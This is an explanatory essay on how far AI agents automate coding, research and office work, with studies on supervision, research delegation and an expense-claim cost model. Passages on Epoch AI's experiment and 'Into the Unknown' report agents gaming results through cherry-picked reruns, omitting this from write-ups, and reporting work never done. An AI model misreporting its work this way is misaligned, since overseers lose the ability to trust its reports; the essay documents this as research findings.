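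People report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. This contrast is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, although value isn't the same as speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much such impressions had differed from the measurements.

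### How much agents do alone

In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). METR put Claude Code's share of saved changes across GitHub at about 4% in February.

Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Neither figure measures how much work AI has saved people. Epoch AI points out that estimates based on output overstate the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or something else.

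Anthropic studied how closely people supervise agents by measuring how long each turn in Claude Code lasts, from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn was over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn.

Users gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Newcomers let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had stopped approving every action and instead intervened when something went wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

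People also make most of the decisions about what to do. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Sessions with users who were novices in the subject reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. The study covers only interactive use, so it leaves out agents that run without anyone in the conversation. These agents account for a substantial share of activity and are the most likely cases of automation.

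OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily Codex users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves a user less than eight minutes for each hour of agent work, far too little to watch it all. The Next Web questions how representative these employees are, since OpenAI sells the product and may encourage its staff to use it.

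### Open-ended research

Research is a harder test of delegation because the agent has to decide what to try and when a result is good enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

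Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI accounted for Sol's slower training and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary at random around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

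Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably encountered SDPO in their training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without identifying it as such. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a target score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model charges. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference.

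The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Subagents acting as reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

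Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the mistakes. Sol made most of them again, though it used up its budget in just over two days. The evidence is still limited because there were only two research questions and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

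They found no significant cheating, whereas Epoch AI did. The tasks may explain the difference, because Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, while these agents could write an honest paper about a failed idea.

In a larger test from October, *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each, following research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had not yet published. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

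The newest models also fall short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Yet thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Other people had already stated those problems, and experts can tell whether a solution is right. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at judging for themselves which result would be worth having.

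### What one expense claim costs

An employer will care less about *h* than about money. Suppose an expense claim like the one in OSWorld 2.0 takes a worker 96 minutes, about the median for that test. At $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second experiment, the labor costs $80. If the worker gets one claim in 50 wrong, and each wrong claim costs the firm $500, errors add an average of $10 per claim, which brings the full cost by hand to $90.

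Now suppose an agent does the job in 150 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its input, and writes 50,000 tokens in total. At Fable 5.2's prices, with caching, the model charges come to about $9. The user spends 6 minutes on instructions ($5) and 12 minutes on checking ($10). The check finds nine out of ten bad claims, and each of these takes 48 minutes to repair ($40). If *q* is the share of claims that the agent gets wrong, the expected cost in dollars is

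with a check: 9 + 5 + 10 + *q*(0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 500) = 24 + 86*q*

without a check: 9 + 5 + 500*q* = 14 + 500*q*

| Share of claims the agent gets wrong | Cost without a check | Cost with a check | User's time with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | $304 | $74 | 43 minutes |
| 10% | $64 | $33 | 22 minutes |
| 1% | $19 | $25 | 18 minutes |

The first row uses Fable 5.1's failure rate on OSWorld 2.0. Even this agent is cheaper than the worker if somebody checks its claims, but it would be ruinously expensive without a check. With checking, the user still spends 45% of the time the job would take by hand.

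The failure rate affects the total more than the model's price does. In the first row, failures account for $50 of the $74, and model charges for only $9. Making the model free would save no more than cutting the failure rate by about ten percentage points. Model charges are also falling quickly. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2's partial score on *Agents' Last Exam* at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

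Model charges used to matter more. In June, an attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 in the benchmark's own scaffold cost about $72. At its 79% failure rate, each claim would have cost about $155 under the same assumptions, far more than the worker costs.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a missed error. If a wrong claim cost $5,000, the agent in the first row would cost $335 per claim even with a check, compared with $180 for the worker. A firm might therefore use the agent for taxi receipts but not for tax returns, even though the two jobs take the same number of steps.

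Checking takes more time than it saves when the agent gets fewer than about 2.4% of claims wrong. At 1%, the user can skip the check and spend only the 6 minutes on instructions, so *h* is about 6% and the job is close to automated. But the user has to check hundreds of claims to know that the failure rate is that low.

### From assistance to automation

Many people in the industry expect agents to automate general computer work soon. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's time horizons, which rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Clark adds that programmers increasingly let AI write the tests and check the code as well. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, Luna.

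Anthropic believes its models can handle more independence than users give them, partly because the longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model appeared. If so, *h* could fall even if models didn't improve, as people learn which work they no longer need to check.

The main objection is that a benchmark gives the agent a clear statement of the job, which a worker often has to produce. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of professional work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect rising scores to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI can take over a whole profession.

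In the expense claim example, specifying and checking the work become the bottleneck. If the agent were perfect and instantaneous, but the user still spent 6 minutes instructing it and 12 minutes checking, each claim would take 18 minutes of the user's time instead of the 96 it takes by hand. The user could then finish at most about 5.3 times as many claims. Running more agents at once wouldn't raise this limit, because each claim would still need those 18 minutes.

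Supporters can reply that AI will take over the checking too. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives this some support, because the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. The agents also failed to make good use of the criticism.

Specifying the task is harder to hand over, because the agent can't always find out what the user wants. But a specification can be reused. If a firm takes five hours to write down its rules for expense claims and then processes 300 claims, the writing took one minute per claim. The firm can also check the first few hundred claims closely and later ones rarely, as long as the work stays the same. Repetitive office jobs are therefore much better candidates for automation than research projects, which each need a new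 specification and a new judgment of quality.

Even a one-off job can need little instruction if its owner will accept almost any route to the goal. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes giving Fable 5.2 a two-sentence instruction to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick can judge the result by the money it brings in, but that will take a year.
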